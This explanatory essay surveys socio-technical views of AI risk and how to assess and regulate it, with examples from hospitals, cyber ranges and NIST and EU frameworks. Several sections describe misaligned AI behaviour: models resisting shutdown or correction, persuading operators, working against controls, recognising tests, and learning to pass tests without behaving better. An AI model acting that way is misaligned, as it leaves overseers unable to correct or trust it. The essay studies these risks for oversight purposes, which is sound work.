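Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices let criminals attack infrastructure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Governments are too busy with domestic crises and failing infrastructure to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

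A simple calculation shows how harms that look manageable one at a time could become catastrophic together. Suppose a country has four ways to recover from a major attack, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. All four fail together once in 10,000 attacks. If gradual damage raises each chance to 50%, all four fail once in 16 attacks. Inspectors who looked at each safeguard separately would find it five times as likely to fail, while the chance of losing all of them had risen 625-fold. (The numbers are invented, and safeguards that all need electricity would be more likely to fail together.)

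If Kasirzadeh is right, the debate over whether to focus on present or long-term harms is partly mistaken, because some present harms are early stages of long-term ones. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered from the disruption, so Kasirzadeh still has to explain why recovery would be impossible.

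Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both gradual scenarios leave out opposition. In Jedlička's reading of them, each change reinforces the next and society moves towards catastrophe without serious resistance. Real societies contain unions, protest movements, rival governments and people who object to being told that something is inevitable. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI. This upheaval could happen before such AI arrives.

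This criticism is partly fair. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would make this hard. They also propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue and legal limits on what AI may decide. In these scenarios, people resist but generally lose. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome is less certain, but not that it would be better, because a violent conflict over AI could also be a catastrophe.

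### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they take a broader view and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

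Their case for slow effects rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for no more than 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict sepsis from the treatment for it.

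Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene after a developer builds a more capable model. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They admit that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to build better versions of themselves, known as recursive self-improvement.

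In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they made clear that slow adoption is not their main argument about safety, although readers often treat it that way. An attacker can use a new model without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator, so their argument about misuse relies instead on defenders being able to benefit from AI as much as attackers do, and on hospitals, power companies and other likely targets being able to withstand attacks. For misaligned systems, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

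The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. This objection is logically correct, and although Narayanan and Kapoor offer further reasons for their view, most of them concern the economy. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, describes one from May 2025 as arguing that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden impacts. Yudkowsky denies this, and decades of experience with electricity can't settle the question, because electricity has never had aims of its own.

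Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could take just as long. The two accounts differ more over what people will do as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate much of that work, because a company that checks its AI's decisions will be slower than one that doesn't.

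### Risk from a system, not from AI

Kroll and colleagues object to how the other positions frame the question. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", whether the supposed source is AI itself as a disaster or hypothetical future inventions, especially when these questions distract from how risk arises in real systems. Studies of disasters in many industries have found that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act for political, economic or organisational reasons. Kroll and colleagues see no reason why AI should need a new theory of safety.

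They use "AI system" to mean the whole socio-technical system, including its people, incentives and procedures. They think alignment training and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour are necessary, but that these check only one component of that system. Even a large model that looks like a single component combines many sources of data and many human decisions.

Engineers can apply their position to systems that already exist, which is a great practical advantage. It is less help in deciding whether to build something new, because there is no deployed system to study yet. It also usually assumes that the people who run a system are trying to avoid accidents. Unlike an O-ring, a misaligned model might work against the controls around it. System safety could borrow from security engineers, who plan for opponents who adapt, but the disasters that Kroll and colleagues discuss offer little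 experience with a component that resists its controls.

Rejecting the phrase "risk from AI" doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky is right. Kroll and colleagues say the best way to deal with a hazard is to design the system so that the hazard doesn't arise. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's premises could use this principle to argue against building superintelligence at all.

### Does dangerous behaviour depend on context?

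Developers try to give models good aims through alignment training. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that only some of this training carries over to new settings, so a developer may not be able to test a model in a few settings and trust it in the rest.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from making the choice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. When the researchers instead trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits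 did not.

So a good test result can mean either that a model will behave well elsewhere or that it has learned to do well on the test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic about alignment training in general, writing in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize better than others, since Lindsey was describing what often happens. The Kutasov experiments are stronger evidence for particular methods, but they cover older models and a limited number of settings.

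Both sides can use these findings. If a model's behaviour varies with the setting, Kroll and colleagues are right that nobody can establish its safety by testing it in isolation. But Yudkowsky worries most about a setting in which the model could really escape human control, and nobody can safely rehearse that setting. If good behaviour often fails to carry over from one setting to another, good behaviour in every ordinary setting is limited reassurance about that one. Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model. That may still be true of an ability the model lacks entirely, but these findings make it harder to apply to a model's aims.

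Researchers could test the disagreement by training increasingly capable models to have a known wrong aim, then placing copies of each in simulated workplaces with different tools, supervisors and incentives. If the amount of harm still varied widely between workplaces as the models became more capable, context would matter as much as the socio-technical view implies. If the most capable models did similar harm in every workplace, there would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky and Bostrom's view than there is now. The test would require models that could not tell the simulation from real work, and even then the result might not hold for systems far more capable than those tested.

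### Can outside defences keep pace?

Two British findings from late 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They had no human help and no planted weakness to find, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

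In November, however, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre had recorded "a marked rise" in attacks since September, but thought they were only faster, cheaper and more persistent than before.

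| | AI Security Institute | NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Two of the most capable models, with safeguards off | People using automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access |
| Target | One hardened simulated network | Real organisations |
| Defenders | Nobody responding to the attack | Whatever each organisation had |
| What the finding describes | What the models could do | What attackers had done so far |

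Both findings can be true because the institute measured what the models can do, while the NCSC described how people use them. Most criminals don't yet have the best models with their safeguards off, and they have little reason to attack a hardened network when others are easier. The institute's task was also easier because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company that noticed the intruder and cut off its access might have stopped it.

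The NCSC's finding is less comforting than it sounds, because many organisations don't follow good practice. Suppose criminals attack 10,000 organisations a month, half of which do. Attacks succeed against 1% of the well-protected organisations and 20% of the others, so there are 1,050 successful attacks. If cheaper AI lets criminals attack ten times as many organisations, there will be 10,500. Good practice would still stop 99% of attacks, but the number of victims would be ten times as high. (These figures are invented.)

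Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from May 2026 fits this evidence fairly well. They point out that automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Defenders ended up with the advantage partly because they have better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that early internet attacks briefly overwhelmed defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing at such places and to reward people who report flaws. They think restrictions on models can help for only a few months, because downloadable models soon catch up.

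Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long that takes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If the gap stays at six to seven months, criminals will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. Defenders therefore have until roughly then to prepare, and the NCSC's finding may not hold afterwards.

Defences may keep pace with attacks in some fields but not others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those stages, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such checks should help against most human attackers, but it is less clear that they would help against a superintelligence, which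 could look for a way round every one. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap that changes over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the capacity of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control for people's capacity to monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave a comfortable margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that testing the models alone measures C_AI but not C_control.

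The AI Security Institute could repeat its exercise with professional defenders who have equally capable AI. If the defenders usually stopped the attack at a reasonable cost, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be much stronger. The NCSC could also track the share of real attacks that good practice would have prevented. If that share fell steadily from "nearly all" as better models spread, it would suggest that defences were not keeping up.

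### Can people still correct the system?

Most of the failures described earlier were correctable. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would prevent such corrections, since nearly any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off or changed. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues expect, people might be able to switch off any particular system, but their company or country would have come to depend on it too much to do so.

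The Medicare breach shows that correction can fail even without resistance or dependence. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at once, but it noticed the breach only afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that controlling AI doesn't require scientific breakthroughs, but companies can still fail to control it. Kroll and colleagues would expect this, since they regard safety as continual work that no technical solution can finish.

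People who are supposed to correct an AI system must also be able to resist its arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts somewhat against the prediction, although donors may not think they are acting against their interests. A more direct experiment would test whether an AI system can talk trained operators out of shutting it down when they have good reason to shut it down.

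Developers can test for the resistance that Yudkowsky expects by giving models a goal that a shutdown would frustrate, then checking whether the models try to avoid the shutdown and whether the controls hold. Consistent compliance would be encouraging, but a model might comply because it recognised the test or had no realistic chance of avoiding the shutdown. Controls that held against models doing their best to evade them would be stronger evidence, at least for models of that ability.

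Dependence would need a different test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. A lasting fall in labour's share would support their account but would not be enough to show dependence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people can delegate a great deal and still be able to take the work back. A ministry or hospital could test this by switching off an AI system for a day each year and recording how much of its own work it could still do. If that amount fell every year, the institution would be losing the ability to correct the system, even though it could still switch it off.

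## How can socio-technical risk be assessed in practice?

A hospital could switch off its AI system for a day to test whether staff can manage without it, but it also needs to know what could go wrong while the system is running. Assessors can test the system, watch people use it, trace how information passes between staff and software, or measure how well a whole country would cope if something went wrong.

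### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each covering more context than the last. Capability evaluations test the AI system and its parts. Human interaction evaluations study the people who use the system or see its output. Systemic impact evaluations look for effects on society, the economy and the environment.

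Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, testers can ask a chatbot factual questions and count the false answers. This takes few resources, and they can automate it and repeat it for every new version. But a false answer misleads people only if they believe it, so at the interaction layer researchers measure what people believe after seeing the output. That depends on who they are, what they are using the chatbot for and whether the product clearly labels AI-generated content. It also depends on the medium, since experiments have found that people believe false information more readily in a video than in text. At the systemic layer, researchers look for damage to public knowledge or to trust in the media, which also depends on whether a country has fact-checkers that people listen to. They could survey trust over several years, but they would struggle to separate the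 chatbot's effect from the effects of other events.

Some harms are hard to detect at one layer and large at the next. Suppose 50% of people would believe a false claim anyway, and using a chatbot raises this to 51%. Among 100 million users, that is a million more people misled. But an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots had about 1,300 participants in total, and a trial of that size would almost certainly miss an effect this small.

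Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most assessed the capability layer, and few assessed human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters tested text output, four tested audio and none tested video. Coverage was incomplete even for popular topics. They found 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups, but several considered only gender or skin colour and left out traits such as age, religion and disability.

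That count is three years old and may have missed some evaluations. But an obvious cause of the imbalance remains. Developers also use capability tests to improve their next model, and studies of users cost more and are less useful for that purpose.

### Tracing how control fails

The three layers help an assessor decide what kinds of evidence to collect, but not which failures to look for. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, is a procedure for finding those failures. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone gives a wrong instruction, or a right one at the wrong time, often because they misunderstand what is happening.

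For example, a small emergency department might use software that suggests an urgency level for each new patient, from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait), based on symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. A triage nurse confirms or changes the level, and the final level sets the patient's place in the queue.

The assessors begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying while waiting. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard here is that a patient waits longer than is safe for their condition.

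Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. In this department, managers set staffing and targets and see waiting times. The software suggests a level to the nurse, the nurse sets it, and a doctor calls patients from the queue. The software's maker updates it and may or may not learn which suggestions nurses changed.

For each action in the diagram, the assessors then ask four questions about how it could be unsafe. These are possible answers for the nurse's decision:

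| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The software is down, and a patient waits without a level |
| Someone takes it when it is wrong | The nurse confirms level 4 for a patient having a heart attack |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse sets the level before the blood pressure reading arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A patient gets worse in the waiting room but stays at level 4 |

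Finally, they look for causes. In the last example, the software correctly calculated the level once, when the patient arrived. The screen displays the level in a coloured box that appears to update continuously, so the nurse assumes the software is still monitoring the patient. Nobody has the job of rechecking the patient, because the managers' target covers only the time to the first assessment. An accuracy test would count this case as a success. Without changing the model, the hospital could display the time of the last reading, sound a reminder after 30 minutes and include rechecks in the target.

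The heart attack could have been missed for different reasons. The patient may speak little English, and the nurse types "stomach pain". Or the nurse may never hear what happened to earlier patients, and so cannot learn when the software is unreliable.

STPA needs no special equipment, but it takes up the time of people who know how the department really works. This diagram has five actions (setting staffing, updating the software, suggesting a level, setting it and calling a patient), so the assessors have 20 questions to answer before they start on causes. An assessment of a large hospital would involve many more. Assessors can find only the failures they think of, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely these are. Flehmig and colleagues point out that even researchers who recommend this approach for AI use it to identify risks, not to evaluate them. The department could end up with a list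 of 40 ways a patient might be harmed without knowing which are common and which are rare.

The method also needs a system to draw. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make a diagram of every customer's waiting room.

### Watching people use the system

In field testing, researchers observe people using a system in fairly realistic conditions, often over several sessions. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that this is still quite new in AI evaluation. NIST tried it in a pilot called ARIA, for which five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

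The pilot used three everyday tasks as safe substitutes for more serious ones. In the first, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it planned meals around someone's diet, which stood in for risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. In the third, it gave travel advice, which tested whether it would confidently state falsehoods. An application could also fail by withholding information it was allowed to give.

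NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. Field testers used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a trip they might take, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators together assessed 508 conversations. Even in these simple tasks, it was often hard to say whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of 964 judgements, the annotators answered yes 185 times, answered no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times.

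NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples:

| | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. Of the three kinds of test, model testing gave the lowest risk score for the travel and television applications and the highest for the meal application, so it didn't err consistently in one direction. Some of the difference between the tests may come from the scoring, since they didn't use all the same questions.

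The overall score in each example is the worst of the three test scores. The meal application's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from eight fixed prompts, although it scored much better with real users. Taking the worst score is cautious, but it can hide what went wrong. The television application did worst in field testing because users gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, while its risk score for revealing spoilers to them was zero. A hospital that saw only the 4.29 wouldn't know whether the application was dangerous or just not very useful.

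*Branching Out* (2025), which explains how the scores work, says nobody should use the pilot's results to rank models, because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot also left out the systemic layer. NIST planned to start with risks that appear in conversations with users and perhaps later study wider effects, such as those on the workforce.

It is unclear whether ARIA will have a second round. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official said later versions would let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they were willing to take. But the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, describes only documents from the pilot. In July 2026 NIST launched a different programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026,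 *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes its purpose as grading models' performance, which is closer to capability testing.

Even a well-designed assessment is of little use to people who can't see its results, and some of ARIA's findings may never have been published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems as part of the programme and found 139 new ways to break them. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

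Field testing requires people's time more than any other resource. Singapore ran a separate pilot in 2025 that tested AI applications in real settings. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that human experts are critical at every stage. Language models can help judge the results, but people have to design that process carefully and check the models' judgements against their own.

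### Putting social factors into numbers

Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the estimated risk by a socio-technical alignment factor of at most 2. They would estimate the factor from three things: how clearly the developers explain the technology, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the technology, and how strong the organisation's training and safety culture are. The factor can fall below 1, and so reduce the estimated risk, only if all three are good.

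Some invented figures for the hydrogen refuelling example show why the factor is hard to justify. Suppose that when hydrogen leaks, the AI system warns the operators 95% of the time, and they act in time after 90% of warnings. Otherwise, an automatic shutdown takes over, but it fails 1% of the time, causing an accident. Engineers then add safeguards that raise the warning rate to 99%.

| | Leaks with a warning | Warnings operators act on in time | Accidents per 100,000 leaks |
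|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 95% | 90% | 145 |
| After, if operators respond as before | 99% | 90% | 109 |
| After, if the new signals confuse them | 99% | 80% | 208 |

An assessor who assumed that operators would respond as before would predict 109 accidents. If the true number was 208, multiplying by an alignment factor of 1.91 would correct the prediction. But finding the right factor requires measuring how operators respond to the new signals, and an assessor who had done that could put the measured figure, 80%, into the ordinary calculation instead.

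Without such measurements, the factor would have to come from judgement. Flehmig and colleagues don't say how to weight its three parts or why bad organisation could at most double a risk. Applying one number to every scenario is also crude, since better-trained operators wouldn't make the automatic shutdown more reliable. The three headings may still be useful as a checklist to remind an assessor to ask whether 90% was still the right figure.

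*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure how well a country could withstand a particular AI risk. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers existing conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use right after an attack, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

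A trial of the framework in Australia used public data to assess the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological attacks. Using public data costs less than field testing, but the data were hard to interpret. Australia ranked in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The closest available figure for the number of security professionals was Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and most of them presumably do other work.

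Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score. They had no standard for how much resilience is enough and no comparable assessments of other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia was prepared. They did find specific gaps that a government could fix without an overall score, such as the lack of any requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale.

They also suggest that AI developers could use such assessments to decide how strict their safeguards should be in different countries. This makes sense for harms that occur in the user's own country, but it would work badly for cyberattacks, because someone in a well-defended country can use a model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

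### When can an assessor stop?

The context that affects a risk has no natural boundary. A triage nurse's accuracy depends on staffing, which depends on the hospital's budget, which may depend on who wins the next election. If assessors have to study all of this, they will never finish. A hospital might then wait indefinitely for useful software, or lose patience and install it without any assessment.

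One option is to make a narrower claim. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, according to a UK military standard quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The emergency department could argue that its software is acceptably safe for adults who arrive on foot, as long as a nurse confirms every level and rechecks patients every 30 minutes. It could then leave children and ambulance patients out of the assessment, but it would need a new argument before using the software for them.

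British safety engineers also try to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They may accept the remaining risk if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that developers should document what they did about the remaining risk, and that a named risk owner should decide whether to accept it.

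The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after a fire at Windscale, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence of how well they work as regulation. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, a problem that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

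Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for the most capable AI models rely too much on tests shortly before release. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can point to the decisions they made throughout the design as well as to test flights, and they keep checking the aircraft until it is retired. Limits on use are a further problem for general-purpose models. A developer can state the conditions under which a model is safe, but this protects people only if something keeps users within those conditions.

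Assessors can also limit the work by estimating marginal risk, which is the difference an AI system makes to risk compared with not using it. The hospital wouldn't need to study every reason why nurses miss urgent cases, only those the software affects.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how researchers estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks. They first estimate the existing risk from past data, then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, each with four steps, and each step succeeds half the time, so about 63 attacks succeed. If a new model raises the success rate of one step to 80%, 100 attacks succeed, so the model's marginal contribution is about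 37 successful attacks a year. If it also doubles the number of attacks, 200 succeed.

Comparing attacks with and without AI is getting harder. As more attackers use AI, data on attacks without it will become scarce, and researchers may have to run uplift studies, in which they recruit people to attempt tasks with and without a model. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The choice of baseline also matters. If ten developers each release a model that raises the risk by 5% over the previous release, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

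A developer or hospital can also release a system in stages and learn from each one. The emergency department might start with one shift and have a doctor check every level. If the first 300 patients pass without a serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%. After 3,000 such patients, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check in this way and found a bias that earlier tests had missed.

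Staged release works only if people measure the right thing. For example, OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they liked it. Staged release is also a poor test for very rare disasters, since it would take about three million uses without a disaster to be confident that the rate was below one in a million. A misaligned model might behave well until many people depended on it.

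If assessors monitor a system after release, they can pause their assessment and resume it when something changes. Workshop participants suggested recording the assumptions behind every estimate, along with the evidence for each. They thought assessors should update the estimates when an assumption fails, a much more capable model appears or someone documents a new kind of attack, rather than only on fixed dates. The hospital might assume, for instance, that nurses change 10% of the software's suggestions. If that fell to 2%, either the software would have improved or the nurses would have stopped checking, and the hospital could plant known errors to find out which.

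### What risk models can't yet do

Some laws now require developers to assess severe risks but largely leave the method to them. Jackson and colleagues conclude that experts don't yet agree on how to assess these risks. Their report mainly covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and some ways of losing control of AI.

The biggest difficulty is checking whether the estimates are right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Assessors can still test parts of a model, for example by using an uplift study to check an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with one task. They can also vary each assumption to see how much the result changes. Plausible changes sometimes shift the conclusion significantly, in which case a single figure would give false confidence.

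The models also leave a lot out. Researchers can analyse only a few of the ways AI might cause a disaster, so their totals may be lower limits. Most models describe one attack against a fixed defence, although real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Most also treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at others. In the calculation above, which treats the steps as independent, about 6% of attacks succeeded before the new AI model arrived. If attacks that succeeded at one of the four steps always succeeded at the rest, that figure would be 50%. Including these connections quickly becomes impractical, because increasing the number of quantities in a model from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

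Where data are missing, researchers ask experts, but few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Some researchers have tried using language models to simulate experts. This is faster and cheaper, and the results sometimes agree well with those of human experts. But it relies on AI systems to assess the dangers of AI, and more capable systems might give biased answers if they detected the question's purpose.

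Workshop participants favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might produce very different estimates of the expected damage, yet the same safeguard might prevent the most damage in both. A hospital or developer could then choose that safeguard with some confidence, but it still couldn't tell the public how safe the system was.

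## What do laws and standards require beyond testing the model?

A government can require a hospital to look for certain dangers in its software, keep a trained person in charge and report what goes wrong, but it can't require the hospital to know exactly how safe the software is. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known American set of such rules, is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding. Its duties about powerful models already apply, but most of its duties about how people use AI don't start until December 2027 or later.

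### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing runs through the other three. The emergency department with the triage software could apply them like this:

| Function | What NIST asks for | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Clear roles, with senior leaders responsible for decisions about risk | An executive answers for the software, and somebody has the job of rechecking patients |
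| Map | A record of the purpose, the users, the setting and how people will oversee the output | The hospital notes that nurses are rushed and that some patients speak little English |
| Measure | Tests in conditions similar to real use, repeated while the system is running | Nurses try the software on the department's own mix of patients |
| Manage | A decision on whether to proceed, then monitoring and a way to switch the system off | Managers compare the software with hiring another nurse, and plan for a breakdown |

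Organisations consider most of the context during mapping, which NIST expects most of them to do before they measure anything. By the end of mapping, they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or use the system. The hospital could therefore reject the software without testing its accuracy, on the grounds that nobody has time to recheck patients in the waiting room. NIST also asks organisations to write down the risks they can't measure, and to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes.

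Organisations can pick whichever parts of the framework suit them, and NIST stresses that its suggested actions aren't a checklist. This flexibility helps because a hospital and a bank need different safeguards. But a company could adopt the parts about testing, skip those about context and still advertise that it uses the framework. NIST also asks organisations to manage risks from other companies' software, but the framework gives them no power to get information from those companies. A large hospital can insist on this information in a contract, while a small clinic may have to accept what the supplier offers.

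### The White House's changes

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) quoted this recommendation in a March presentation and listed a revised framework as future work. In July 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress on its website, and it does not appear to have published one since.

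The effect will depend on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. Misinformation and climate change don't appear by name in the four functions, although one item covers environmental impact. Diversity, equity and inclusion do appear, in an item under which people with different backgrounds, disciplines and experience should inform decisions about risk. NIST could delete that item and keep a separate one on evaluating fairness and bias. If it removed both, organisations following the framework would have much less reason to look for harms like those the American hospital score caused.

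One argument for the change is that a voluntary framework needs users of every political persuasion, and some companies may avoid one that seems to take sides. "Misinformation" is a particularly awkward term for a government agency to use, because someone has to decide what is false, and companies might respond by suppressing lawful speech. Supporters can also argue that who works for a company is a separate question from whether its software is safe.

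The hospital score is a good reason to doubt that last argument, since someone familiar with the difficulties Black patients face in getting care might have questioned using cost as its target. NIST similarly supports diverse teams because they can expose unstated assumptions. Experience of how patients get care would probably have helped more here than demographic variety alone, so a revision could keep much of the benefit by asking for relevant experience. Removing references to misinformation would be harder to make up for, because a developer can't manage the risk that its chatbot misleads people without some way of naming that risk.

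### EU duties that depend on the use

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules for a system depend mostly on how it is used. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and recognising employees' emotions at work. Other uses are "high-risk", including sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties for high-risk systems could therefore apply when a model sorts job applications but not when the same model sorts holiday photographs.

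For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Providers must also help those people stay aware that they may trust the output too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must monitor how the system works in practice.

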